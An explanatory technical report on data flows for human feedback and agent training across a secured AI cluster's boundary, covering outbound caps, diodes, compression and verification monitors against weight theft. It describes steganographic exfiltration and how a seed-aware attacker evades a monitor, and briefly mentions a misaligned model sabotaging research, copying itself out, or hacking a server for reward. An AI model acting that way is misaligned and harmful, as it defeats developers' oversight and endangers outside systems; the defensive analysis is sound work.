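# Human feedback and agent training environments as two-way data flows across a secured AI cluster's boundary

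## Why post-training sends data out of the cluster that holds the weights

A large language model produces text by calculating with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training covers all later training and turns the predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions or works through a task with software tools. For pre-training, a developer can copy the text into the cluster of machines that holds the weights once, then train without exchanging data with the outside. Post-training, as commonly practised, also relies on people and computers elsewhere. The partly trained model's outputs leave the cluster, a person judges them or another machine acts on them, and the results come back to guide further training.

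This traffic conflicts with a simple defence against theft of the weights, which is to let very little data leave the cluster. If the limit is tight enough, a thief who has broken in cannot copy the weights out in any useful time. Security engineers have proposed such a limit for the most capable models, and a developer who adopts it has to decide what to do about every training process that depends on sending data out.

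### Weights, ratings and tools

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without having to train it, which is why RAND, a US policy research organisation, considers them the main target for theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Rebuilding a leading model from scratch takes training data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief still needs hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture (how the calculation is laid out), but RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, and thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. These prices date from 2024 and apply to older models, but the argument depends only on the gap between training and running costs. The size of the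 weights helps defenders, because frontier models take up terabytes of storage and a copy takes time to move, which makes the theft easier to notice or prevent.

As a simplified example, suppose a developer wants to use human ratings to make a model's answers to questions about medicines clearer. The model produces two answers to a question about side effects. The question and both answers leave the cluster and go to a rater, often someone working for an outside vendor, who marks the better answer. That choice, called a preference comparison, comes back to the developer. The developer collects many of these comparisons and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. Training then adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs score higher with the reward model.

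In reinforcement learning with tools, a machine responds to the model's outputs. The developer builds an environment consisting of a task, its tools, a starting state and a scoring rule. A typical environment might be a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests. The model outputs a command, a sandbox (an isolated machine or container) executes it, and the model receives the resulting text and outputs the next command. After a number of steps, the scoring rule runs the tests. Training makes the sequences of commands that scored well more likely. If the sandbox runs on a cloud provider's machines, or the task needs a software package from a public repository or a page from the live web, data crosses the cluster's boundary during the attempt, perhaps many times.

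Both methods contain a return loop, a process that sends data out across a boundary and needs an answer back to continue. Buying a finished data set and carrying it in on a disk is not a return loop, because no data from the model has to leave first.

Ordinary AI data centers are designed to handle this kind of traffic. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a reference architecture in which dedicated transfer nodes move data quickly between internal storage and external systems, because training and services often rely on outside data. It mentions in one sentence that some high-security centers can limit the rate of traffic at the gateways in both directions. It also states that AI data centers lack established security standards, so a developer who wants something stricter has to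 work from proposals.

### The two zones of the SL5 draft

One such proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The name comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sorted protection for model weights into five security levels, with Level 5, or SL5, the highest. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. It assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion.

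The document is a non-binding preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and the Task Force expects to revise it heavily. Its acknowledgements list security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the whole document. It isn't safe to assume that any company works this way today, because *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, says that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5.

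The design has one isolated zone inside another. The larger zone, here called the secured network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Researchers work there, and experiments run there. When a model writes and runs research code, the code executes in confined machines on this network. Less capable models whose theft would matter less can also run there. The secured network may span several sites, including city offices, as long as encrypted links join them and every site meets the same physical standards.

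It contains one or more weight enclaves. An enclave holds the weights of the protected models and the systems that must read those weights directly. Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that require this direct access: training, inference (running the model to produce outputs), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal calculations). Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave. Each enclave stays within a single building, and no network cable may join two enclaves directly.

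The two boundaries have different rules. Requests to the model, its responses and new code can all cross the inner boundary, the edge of the enclave, but hardware limits how much may flow outward, and any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. At the outer boundary, the edge of the secured network, the draft prohibits all external network connections. Outside data can still come in through a physically separate staging area, after screening. The prohibition makes no exception for one-way or filtering devices, so on a strict reading it rules out a live link to a rating vendor or a public website, and a batch of model outputs for outside raters would have to leave some other way, for instance on a disk after review.

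An agent whose sandbox is in the secured network therefore crosses only the inner boundary, where traffic is permitted up to a limit, while a rater at an outside company is beyond both boundaries. The draft does not yet specify the inner limit. Thiergart and colleagues list the bandwidth thresholds among their open questions and say only that organisations should calibrate them to the size of the model and the threat.

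### Diodes, guards and outbound caps

Governments have separated secret networks from less secret ones for decades, and the parts they use are the obvious candidates for these two boundaries.

NIST's *Data Diode* glossary entry defines a data diode as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end, a detector at the other, and no means of sending light back. This physical restriction holds even when an intruder controls the computers on both sides. Owners choose the direction based on the threat. A secret network can use an inward-pointing diode to take in outside data without releasing any, while a power station can use an outward-pointing one to publish its meter readings without letting anyone on the internet send it a command.

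A guard is a device or program that passes data between two zones only if the data matches fixed rules. NIST uses the term for a computer system that acts as a gateway between systems with different security policies and that their owners trust to mediate transfers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) gives fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a typical use. A guard would suit preference comparisons returning to the cluster, because its rule could admit only an item number followed by the letter A or B. Outbound data is harder to check because two paragraphs of free text about side effects have no fixed format, and a rule that admits any English prose would let a great deal through. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes an approach to managing the risk in each data flow, and cautions against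 thinking of such protection as a single appliance that removes the risk.

An outbound cap is a hardware-enforced limit on how many bytes may leave a zone in a given time. It limits theft even when nobody detects it. If an intruder disguises the weights as ordinary responses and fools every monitor, the total that gets out in a month still can't exceed the cap. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit low enough that removing a full copy, which takes the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate, would take unacceptably long. They assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to cross, and say that other controls have to take over if it is not. A cap is also stronger than the volume monitoring that New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) recommends in *Diodes* (2025), where staff watch for sudden changes in the amount of data passing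 through, because monitoring only works if someone acts on the alarm in time.

None of these devices was designed for a process that needs a reply before it can continue. If a single outward diode sits between the model and the sandbox in the coding task above, the model's command reaches the sandbox and runs, but the test results have no path back. The model never receives the observation on which its next command depends, so the attempt stops at the first step. If the diode points inward instead, the command cannot leave the cluster. Even ordinary file transfer is difficult, because the usual internet protocols rely on the receiver acknowledging what arrives. Diode systems have to end the normal connection on one side and start a new one on the other.

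A return loop can run over two one-way links that point in opposite directions, an established practice for classified networks. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), from New Zealand's GCSB, requires two-way gateways between networks of different classification to have separate upward and downward paths, with a diode and physically separate equipment on each. This separation makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to break in and to carry information out. The document also says that such gateways are generally restricted to highly structured formal messages, and it requires all exported data to be authorised by designated people and logged. A guard that handles both directions can also carry a return loop.

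A pair of diodes, one inward and one outward, protects the weights less than a single inward diode does. The single diode makes theft over that link physically impossible. Adding an outward diode lets data leave, including the weights, at whatever speed the link supports. Separating the two directions still makes an attack harder, but limiting the loss now requires a cap on the outward path, a guard on it, or people who check what leaves.

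### Four things at risk

Protecting the weights is the first priority in every design discussed so far, and the outbound cap exists mainly for that purpose. The cap works because the weights are large. RAND points out that a model's architecture is far smaller and that an engineer could memorize it, and the same is true of passwords, training recipes and most research ideas. A cap tight enough to hold back terabytes will let all of these through.

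Unreleased outputs are small as well, and a rival can train on them. Guo and Tomlinson describe this method, known as distillation, in which an attacker sends a model many queries, keeps the pairs of inputs and outputs, and trains a smaller, cheaper model to mimic the original. Human feedback gives outsiders this kind of material without any attack. A vendor that handles a rating project holds the prompts, the unreleased model's answers, and a record of which answers people preferred. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect. Sending out less data reduces the risk only in proportion, because each answer is usable on its own, whereas a thief with a hundredth of the weights has no working model.

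The returning data poses a separate danger that limits on outbound traffic do not address. Someone who corrupts the ratings can teach the model a preference its developer never intended. A web page or software package can carry instructions aimed at the model that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. Thiergart and colleagues worry in particular about backdoors, behaviours planted through the training data that stay hidden until a trigger appears. They require screening of everything that enters, but admit that the best available detection does not hold up against sophisticated attackers. In some cases, restricting the format of the data protects the model better than screening does. A rating that can only be A or B may still be wrong, but it cannot contain a hidden instruction.

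The agent itself puts outside systems at risk. A model that learns by trial and error outputs commands nobody has reviewed, and if its sandbox can reach the internet, some of those commands may act on other people's computers. It might flood a website with requests, or break into a server because that earns a high score faster than doing the task. This could happen even if the developer's weights stay safe. Guo and Tomlinson class autonomous agents as insiders, alongside employees and contractors with legitimate access, and note that a program can sometimes break out of its container. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. They leave measures specific to that threat to a later version, but expect the defences against foreign states to address much of it.

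### Four questions for every loop

Whether a particular loop can work within such a design depends on the answers to four practical questions, which are the same for every loop.

- Which boundary does it cross? Commands that run in a sandbox on the secured network cross the inner boundary only. Answers that go to an outside vendor cross both, and the outer one has no network link.
- How many bytes leave? Two short answers amount to a few kilobytes. The full record of a long agent task can be far larger, and a training run produces a great many of them. The total counts against whatever the cap allows.
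- How long can it wait? A batch of ratings can come back days later if the developer plans for it. A model halfway through a coding task needs the output of its last command before it can produce the next one, and expensive hardware may stand idle in the meantime.
- Can its far end move inside? A sandbox is a computer, and a developer can install more of those within the boundary. Raters are people, who would need vetting and a desk in a secured building, and the live web will fit only as a copy.

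## How many bytes an outbound cap can allow

A useful outbound cap is low enough that removing a copy of the weights takes too long, but high enough for everything the developer legitimately sends out. Meeting both conditions may be possible because weights are very large files and text is small. One terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), can hold the weights of a single large model or about 250 billion tokens of English text, at roughly four bytes per token.

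In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) credit Greenblatt with proposing in 2024 to limit uploads from model servers to the minimum that customers need. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack.

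How low the cap can go depends on how much text the model sends out relative to the size of its weights. Models read far more text than they write, and what they read flows inward. Developers can also remove a model's reasoning before transfer. The argument for a low cap is weaker for small models, because their weights are a smaller file to steal and developers tend to generate more text with them, since they are cheap to run.

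### From a cap to a theft time

The shortest possible theft follows from one division:

minimum time to theft = effective size of the weights / outbound cap

At a cap of 10 GB a day, stealing 1 TB takes at least 100 days, even if the thief uses the whole cap. A real thief has to hide the stolen data among legitimate data or crowd out legitimate transfers, and staff would probably notice if their own transfers failed for weeks. For theft through a public service, Brown and colleagues use a fuller model, in which the amount stolen each day is the output per user, times the number of accounts the thief controls, times the fraction of each output that can carry hidden data. They also assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, an illustrative value, a 100-day theft succeeds 37% of the time.

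The effective size is the amount of data the thief has to move, which can be much less than the developer stores. Brown and colleagues report shrinking a model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) sixteenfold, to 1.15 bits per parameter. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6%. They started from 16 bits per parameter, so the reduction is smaller for a developer who already stores weights at 8 bits. A trillion parameters take up about 144 GB at 1.15 bits each, compared with 1 TB at 8 bits. Under the 10 GB cap, the theft time drops from 100 days to just over 14, and the thief's chance of finishing undetected rises from 37% to 87%.

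They claim that reductions of up to a hundredfold are feasible, which would leave about 20 GB, but the evidence is thinner at that end of the range. They compared the shrunken weights of a 70-billion-parameter model with the originals and inferred that an even larger reduction may be possible. A developer choosing a cap that must last for years should probably assume the effective size will keep falling.

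The cap must also exceed the peak of legitimate traffic, which can be well above the average. If a training run sends most of its data in a few busy hours, a cap at the average rate would delay the model's commands and leave expensive hardware idle. But a thief can use the headroom above the average during quiet hours without displacing legitimate traffic. If legitimate traffic over the whole run is L bytes and the cap is k times the average rate, at most k × L bytes can leave during the run. This limit doesn't depend on the run's length, because for the same L, a longer run has a lower average rate but gives the thief proportionally more time.

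k can be smaller for loops that tolerate delay. Answers for human raters can sit in a queue and leave at a steady rate, which brings k close to 1. An agent's commands cannot wait, so the cap has to allow for bursts.

### A reference case

This worked example assumes round numbers for all its inputs because developers publish very few of the real ones. The model has 1 trillion parameters of 8 bits (one byte) each, so its weights take up 1 TB.

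For human feedback, the developer collects 1 million preference comparisons. Each one involves two outputs of 1,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token:

1,000,000 × 2 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 8 GB

This is 0.8% of the size of the weights. The figure excludes the prompts, because the developer can keep a copy of them outside the cluster and refer to them by number.

For agent training, the model produces 10 million trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its actions, the observations that come back and the score. The model itself generates 10,000 tokens in each:

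10,000,000 × 10,000 × 4 bytes = 400 GB

Sending out all the generated tokens would take 400 GB, which is 40% of the size of the weights. A sandbox needs only the tool calls, the commands it has to execute. If these make up a tenth of the generated tokens and the rest stay in the enclave, 40 GB leaves, which is 4% of the size of the weights.

Observations do not count against the cap because they flow inward, though test logs and web pages are often much longer than the commands that produced them. The only outbound traffic they add is the acknowledgements that ordinary internet protocols require, roughly 1% of the data received. If the sandboxes returned 1 TB of observations, the acknowledgements would total about 10 GB, a quarter as much as the commands.

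Each total is a product of its inputs, so a tenfold change in any input changes the total tenfold. Ten million comparisons would come to 80 GB. Trajectories with 100,000 generated tokens would come to 4 TB, four times the size of the weights, or 400 GB counting only the tool calls. With a model of 250 billion parameters, every percentage would be four times as high.

The assumption for human feedback may be low, judging by one published figure. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), which draws on a risk report by Anthropic, says that roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms in eleven months. If each exchange contained one output of 1,000 tokens, the total would be 532 GB, or about 1.6 GB a day. The exchanges probably involved several models and included deliberate safety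 testing, so the amount for any one model would be smaller. Even so, a developer who collects feedback all year could send out far more than 8 GB.

### Compressing text before it leaves

A language model can compress text because much of it is predictable. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the sender and receiver have the same model, the sender can use few bits for likely tokens and more for surprising ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. Arithmetic coding packs these fractions of a bit together. The shared model can be a small one whose theft would matter little, while the protected model stays in the enclave.

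Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an openly available model, to compress real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size. Adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on the conversation's topic, reduced the ratio to 0.09. They measured the original size in token numbers of around 15 to 17 bits each, whereas the reference case allows 32 bits per token for plain characters. A ratio of 0.09 therefore means about 1.5 bits per token, roughly a twentieth of the reference figure.

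The choice of adapter mattered most for code and technical text, where Mistral-7B alone achieved 0.28, adapters for other topics averaged 0.20, and the right adapter achieved 0.10. Since agents' commands are mostly code, a developer would want an adapter trained on earlier commands. The table applies 1.5 bits per token to the reference case, assuming that training text compresses about as well as these conversations did. It also shows the most data that could leave during a run if the cap were three times the average rate (k = 3).

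| | Plain text | Most that could leave | Compressed text | Most that could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 8 GB | 24 GB | 0.4 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Agent training, all generated text | 400 GB | 1,200 GB | 19 GB | 56 GB |
| Agent training, tool calls only | 40 GB | 120 GB | 1.9 GB | 5.6 GB |

With plain text, the cap for the full agent output would allow out more than the 1 TB of weights, and the cap for tool calls would allow out most of a 144 GB compressed copy. With compressed text, none of the caps in the table reaches half of 144 GB. But if thieves could shrink the weights to 20 GB, the cap for all the generated text would again allow out a full copy.

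The saving on tool calls is harder to achieve than the table suggests. Suppose a trajectory sends its 1,000 tokens of commands in 20 steps. Each 50-token command compresses to about 10 bytes, but the addressing information on an ordinary internet packet adds another 40. Unless the developer bundles many commands or designs a more compact format, the 1.9 GB becomes about 10 GB. Both copies of the small model must also calculate exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny numerical difference between two machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. Reviewers also have to read the content before it is compressed or after it is decompressed.

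Giving up the exact wording saves much more. Rinberg and colleagues reached ratios of 0.034 to 0.039 by asking a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressing the result. In their most extreme method, a small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model sends back only the ten answers, one bit each, which gives ratios between 0.0006 and 0.004. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model's side can run the same small model to generate them.

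The experiment used problems that the large model could solve and the small one initially could not. After the ten answers, the small model solved 23% to 72% of them on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But much of this improvement did not come from the large model. On a set of programming problems, the small model reached 37.9% with the large model's answers and 36.4% when it answered its own questions. The large model also had the correct solution available while answering, which it would not have in normal use.

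These lossy methods suit some customer services better than they suit post-training. A rater has to judge the exact words the model produced, because training will make those words more or less likely. A sandbox also has to execute the exact command. Both loops can still use the lossless method.

### Limiting what ordinary text can hide

An intruder who controls the server running the model can hide stolen data in normal-looking answers, a practice called steganography. The server might write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. If the developer can show that outgoing text can carry very few hidden bits, stealing data through that text takes much longer than the cap alone suggests.

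*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the text by recomputing it. A language model picks each token partly at random, using randomness that the computer derives from a starting number called a seed. A second computer with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost all the same tokens. The developer would log every prompt, output and seed, and an isolated verification server would rerun a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model. The server can check a finished output in a single pass, which takes less computing than generating it.

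Because of small rounding differences between runs, the two computers sometimes get different results even without tampering. In the experiments, this left more than one possible token at about 2% of positions. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only where the verifier would accept more than one token. A position where it would accept n tokens can carry at most log2(n) bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

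The developer can check a random sample of messages rather than all of them. Rinberg and colleagues assume a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day as 500 million messages averaging 2 kilobytes each. If 1% of those messages carried stolen data, a random 0.02% sample of the day's messages should include about 1,000 that did.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the room for hidden data was less than 0.5% of the output. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic a day, this lengthens the minimum theft time from about 1 day to more than 200. But if the thief first shrinks the weights to 144 GB, a leak of 5 GB a day would remove them in 29 days. The result also assumes that the verification server is uncompromised, that nobody can alter the logs, and that data has no other way out, such as signals hidden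 in the timing of messages. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for a system that handles billions of tokens.

The later paper *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) deals with false alarms. A thief who steals weights slowly leaves only weak evidence in any one response, but an alarm that goes off at a single odd token will eventually go off at an honest response. In the paper's data, 41% to 87% of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed on a rerun.

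Honest differences mostly occur when the two leading candidates for the next token are almost tied. The team therefore set seven thresholds for the gap between those candidates. For each threshold, they recorded whether a response contained a mismatch with a gap at least that wide. They then used 125 honest responses to calculate a cautious upper estimate, q, of how often this happens without an attack. Each threshold has a running score that starts at 1. After every response, the monitor multiplies it by

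1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the response contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The weight λ depends only on earlier responses and is zero unless they suggest a mismatch rate above q. The scores do not rise on average on honest traffic, but a sustained excess of mismatches pushes them up. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. Ville's inequality limits the chance of this ever happening on honest traffic to 1 in 200. Adding 0.5% for the chance that the estimates of q are too low brings the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the model, the serving system and the mix of prompts remain as they were during calibration.

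The team simulated two kinds of attacker, using 1,000 streams of 250 responses for each setting. An attacker without the seed who hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token set off the alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught the attacker in none of the streams within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest mismatches at wide gaps were more common on that model and made the attacker's harder to detect.

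At 0.03 bits per token, the 2 billion tokens of human feedback in the reference case could hide about 7.5 megabytes, and the 100 billion agent tokens about 375 megabytes. Both are far smaller than a 144 GB copy of the weights. However, these figures apply to two particular attacks, and a better one might hide more. The 2025 bound is more general because it covers anything the verifier would accept.

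Both teams worked with finished models. During post-training the weights keep changing, so the verifier would need the exact version that produced each output, and a calibration made on one version might not hold for the next. The calculation also assumes that only model-generated text leaves. A developer who sends other files out through the same link would need a separate check for them.

### Customer traffic and post-training traffic

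Serving customers produces far more outbound text than post-training does in the reference case. At the assumed 1 TB a day, customer traffic matches the 8 GB of human feedback in about 12 minutes, the 40 GB of agent commands in about an hour, and the full 400 GB of agent output in under ten hours. The 1 TB figure is a rough assumption because providers do not publish their totals, but even a tenth of that traffic would reach 400 GB in four days.

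A developer should therefore put training and public serving behind separate caps. The SL5 draft allows for several weight enclaves, so an enclave used only for training could have a cap hundreds of times lower than one that serves the public. The lower cap would protect models still in development and models the company never releases. Once the developer copies a finished model into an enclave that serves customers, a thief can target that copy, and the higher cap determines how long the theft takes.

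When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, it said it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, which limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until removing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise penetrated its systems deeply. It also found that it had to understand where its data was going to introduce the limits, and that this helped it detect and respond to other threats.

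Anthropic did not say what the limits were or how they applied to human feedback and agent training. They were part of a set of more than 100 security controls designed mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, a lesser threat than the one SL5 addresses. An Anthropic employee, Keri Warr, co-authored the compression paper and both verification papers, so the company is evidently interested in tighter limits, but none of the three papers shows that it uses their methods.

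### Secrets too small for a cap to stop

A cap does not protect small secrets, and verification helps little. A typical encryption key is 256 bits (32 bytes), so at 0.03 bits per token an attacker could hide it in about 8,500 tokens, or nine outputs of 1,000 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates may slow the theft of weights enough to matter but do not prevent the theft of small secrets.

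A training recipe is longer, but not by enough to change the result. Suppose an engineer's notes on how to train the model run to 25,000 words, or about 33,000 tokens. At 1.5 bits per token, they compress to around 6 kilobytes. Hiding them at 0.03 bits per token would take about 1,650 outputs, less than 0.1% of the 2 million that leave for human feedback in the reference case. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, the compression that lets a developer set a lower cap also helps a thief fit more stolen text under it.

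A leaked encryption key can also expose the weights. Under the SL5 draft, transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical media. Someone who steals a disk containing the weights and obtains its 32-byte key can decrypt all of them, even though no more than the key has crossed the network.

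## Human feedback step by step: what goes to rating vendors and what comes back

Human feedback would send out about 8 GB of text in the reference case, a small share of an outbound cap. The contents matter more than the size because nearly all of that text goes to people outside the company. They usually work through a rating vendor, a firm that recruits them to judge model outputs and often runs the software they use.

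### One batch, from prompts to labels

In this example, a developer collects a batch of 100,000 preference comparisons in one week, which is close to the average pace of Meta's Llama 2 project in 2023. Each comparison has a prompt of 200 tokens and, as in the reference case, two outputs of 1,000 tokens each.

The developer first chooses the prompts. OpenAI documented this step unusually well for InstructGPT, the project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into a public test page, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could use their data for training. The team removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal information. Hired raters wrote the remaining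 prompts.

At 4 bytes per token, the prompts in the example batch come to 80 megabytes (MB). Somebody outside the company wrote most of them, so they are not secret, but the selection can be revealing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta made the prompts harder after each round in the areas where the model lagged. Anyone who saw those prompts could work out where the unreleased model was weak.

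Next, the current model generates the outputs inside the weight enclave. They take up 800 MB as plain text, or about 38 MB at the compression rate from the reference case. Once the outputs cross the inner boundary, staff on the secured network can read them, and would probably review them before sending them out on a disk.

Once the text reaches the vendor's platform, many more people can read it, including the raters, the vendor's staff, and possibly the suppliers of the platform's software. In 2022, the raters were a small group. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 50,000 people have used Anthropic's feedback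 platforms more recently, which makes it much harder to vet everyone who sees an unreleased model's answers.

A rater may also pass the text on, sometimes with permission. The protocol in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building reward models, allowed raters to consult search engines and chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek under strict guidelines. These tools can improve the ratings, particularly on factual questions. But a rater who pastes an unreleased model's answer into a competitor's chatbot sends that text to the competitor, and the model's developer may never find out.

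The rater then fills in a form that, in the simplest case, records only which output is better. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters give each output a quality score from 1 to 7 and answer 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output made up facts or gave harmful advice. The score and answers together hold less than 14 bits per output, or under two bytes, and a guard could check them as easily as a single A or B.

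Finally, someone checks the labels before they are used in training. This is difficult because honest raters often disagree, so a deliberately false label is hard to recognise on its own. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test, yet pairs of them agreed only 72.6% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, that rate would mean each rater departed from the majority view about one time in six. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. They decided not to filter raters by agreement and instead checked samples of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

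If the vendor keeps a copy of the batch, it has all the data a competitor would need to train its own reward model.

### What a single label adds

The reward model takes in a prompt and an output, and produces a single number, r. To train it, the developer needs a way to turn two such numbers into a prediction about what a person will choose. The usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, applies the logistic function to the difference between them:

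P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against real choices. The predictions matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings, but a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ratings gave probabilities slightly too close to 50%.

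Suppose the reward model gives answer A about side effects a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. It therefore predicts that a rater will choose A with a probability of 73%. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

- If the rater chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. Training pushes the two scores slightly further apart, with a force of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability).
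- If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. Training pushes the scores towards each other with a force of 0.73.

The label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit. In this example it carries 0.84 bits on average, because the reward model could already partly predict it. To get that label, the developer sent out two answers totalling 8,000 bytes, or 64,000 bits. At one bit each, the 100,000 labels in the weekly batch amount to 12.5 kilobytes. Even a file with an item number and a letter on each line would be under 1 MB.

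Because so little comes back, the developer needs many labels. Ranking several outputs at once makes better use of the outgoing text. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt and trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking. Nine outputs produce 36 pairs, while 36 separate comparisons would require sending out 72 outputs. But the pairs overlap heavily, so a ranking of nine outputs holds at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could hold. When the team shuffled the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised the examples instead of learning a general pattern. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

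The training set had 33,207 prompts, so it contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Even with nine outputs for every prompt, at an assumed 200 tokens each, the outputs would have totalled only about 240 MB.

### Why the outputs have to be new

Once the developer has a reward model, it can train the main model against the reward model's scores without involving more people. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 prompts for this stage, none of which had human labels. This training can run entirely inside the enclave, so in principle a developer could send out one batch for rating, train a reward model on the results and then close the link permanently.

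The obstacle is staleness, meaning how much the model has changed since the data it is learning from was produced. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, explains that a reward model is trained on the initial model's outputs, most of which score low. As the outputs improve during training, the reward model has to judge text unlike anything in its training data.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model to score well on one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two sets of scores broadly agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first reward model.

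Their solution was to have raters compare responses from the newly trained models, then retrain both the reward model and the language model, roughly once a week for about five weeks. This added 22,000 comparisons to the 140,000 already collected from earlier models. Raters preferred the resulting models. The team warned that the raters had probably improved during the project, which could account for part of the difference. The team also ran controlled experiments with the amount of data held fixed.

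InstructGPT shows how much a developer can achieve with little repetition. Most of its comparisons came from models that had learned only from human-written answers, and relatively few came from models already trained against the reward model. Raters still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Fresh outputs therefore improve a process that works to some extent without them, but it is hard to judge from experiments on four-year-old models how much they would help a 2026 model.

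Meta worked on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over 1 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about this kind of training, puts the number at about 1.4 million. Later batches were generally larger because Meta added raters and they got faster with practice. As the model improved, the comparisons became harder, with raters more often marking the two outputs as nearly equal. Conversations also grew longer, so each sample contained more tokens. All else being equal, a developer should expect to send out more bytes per useful label as its model improves.

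For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Old comparisons therefore remain useful for some purposes. A developer can also start from comparisons that other people have published. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta began Llama 2 with 1.5 million of these and kept them in the training mixture throughout, and it did not have to send out any of its own outputs to get them.

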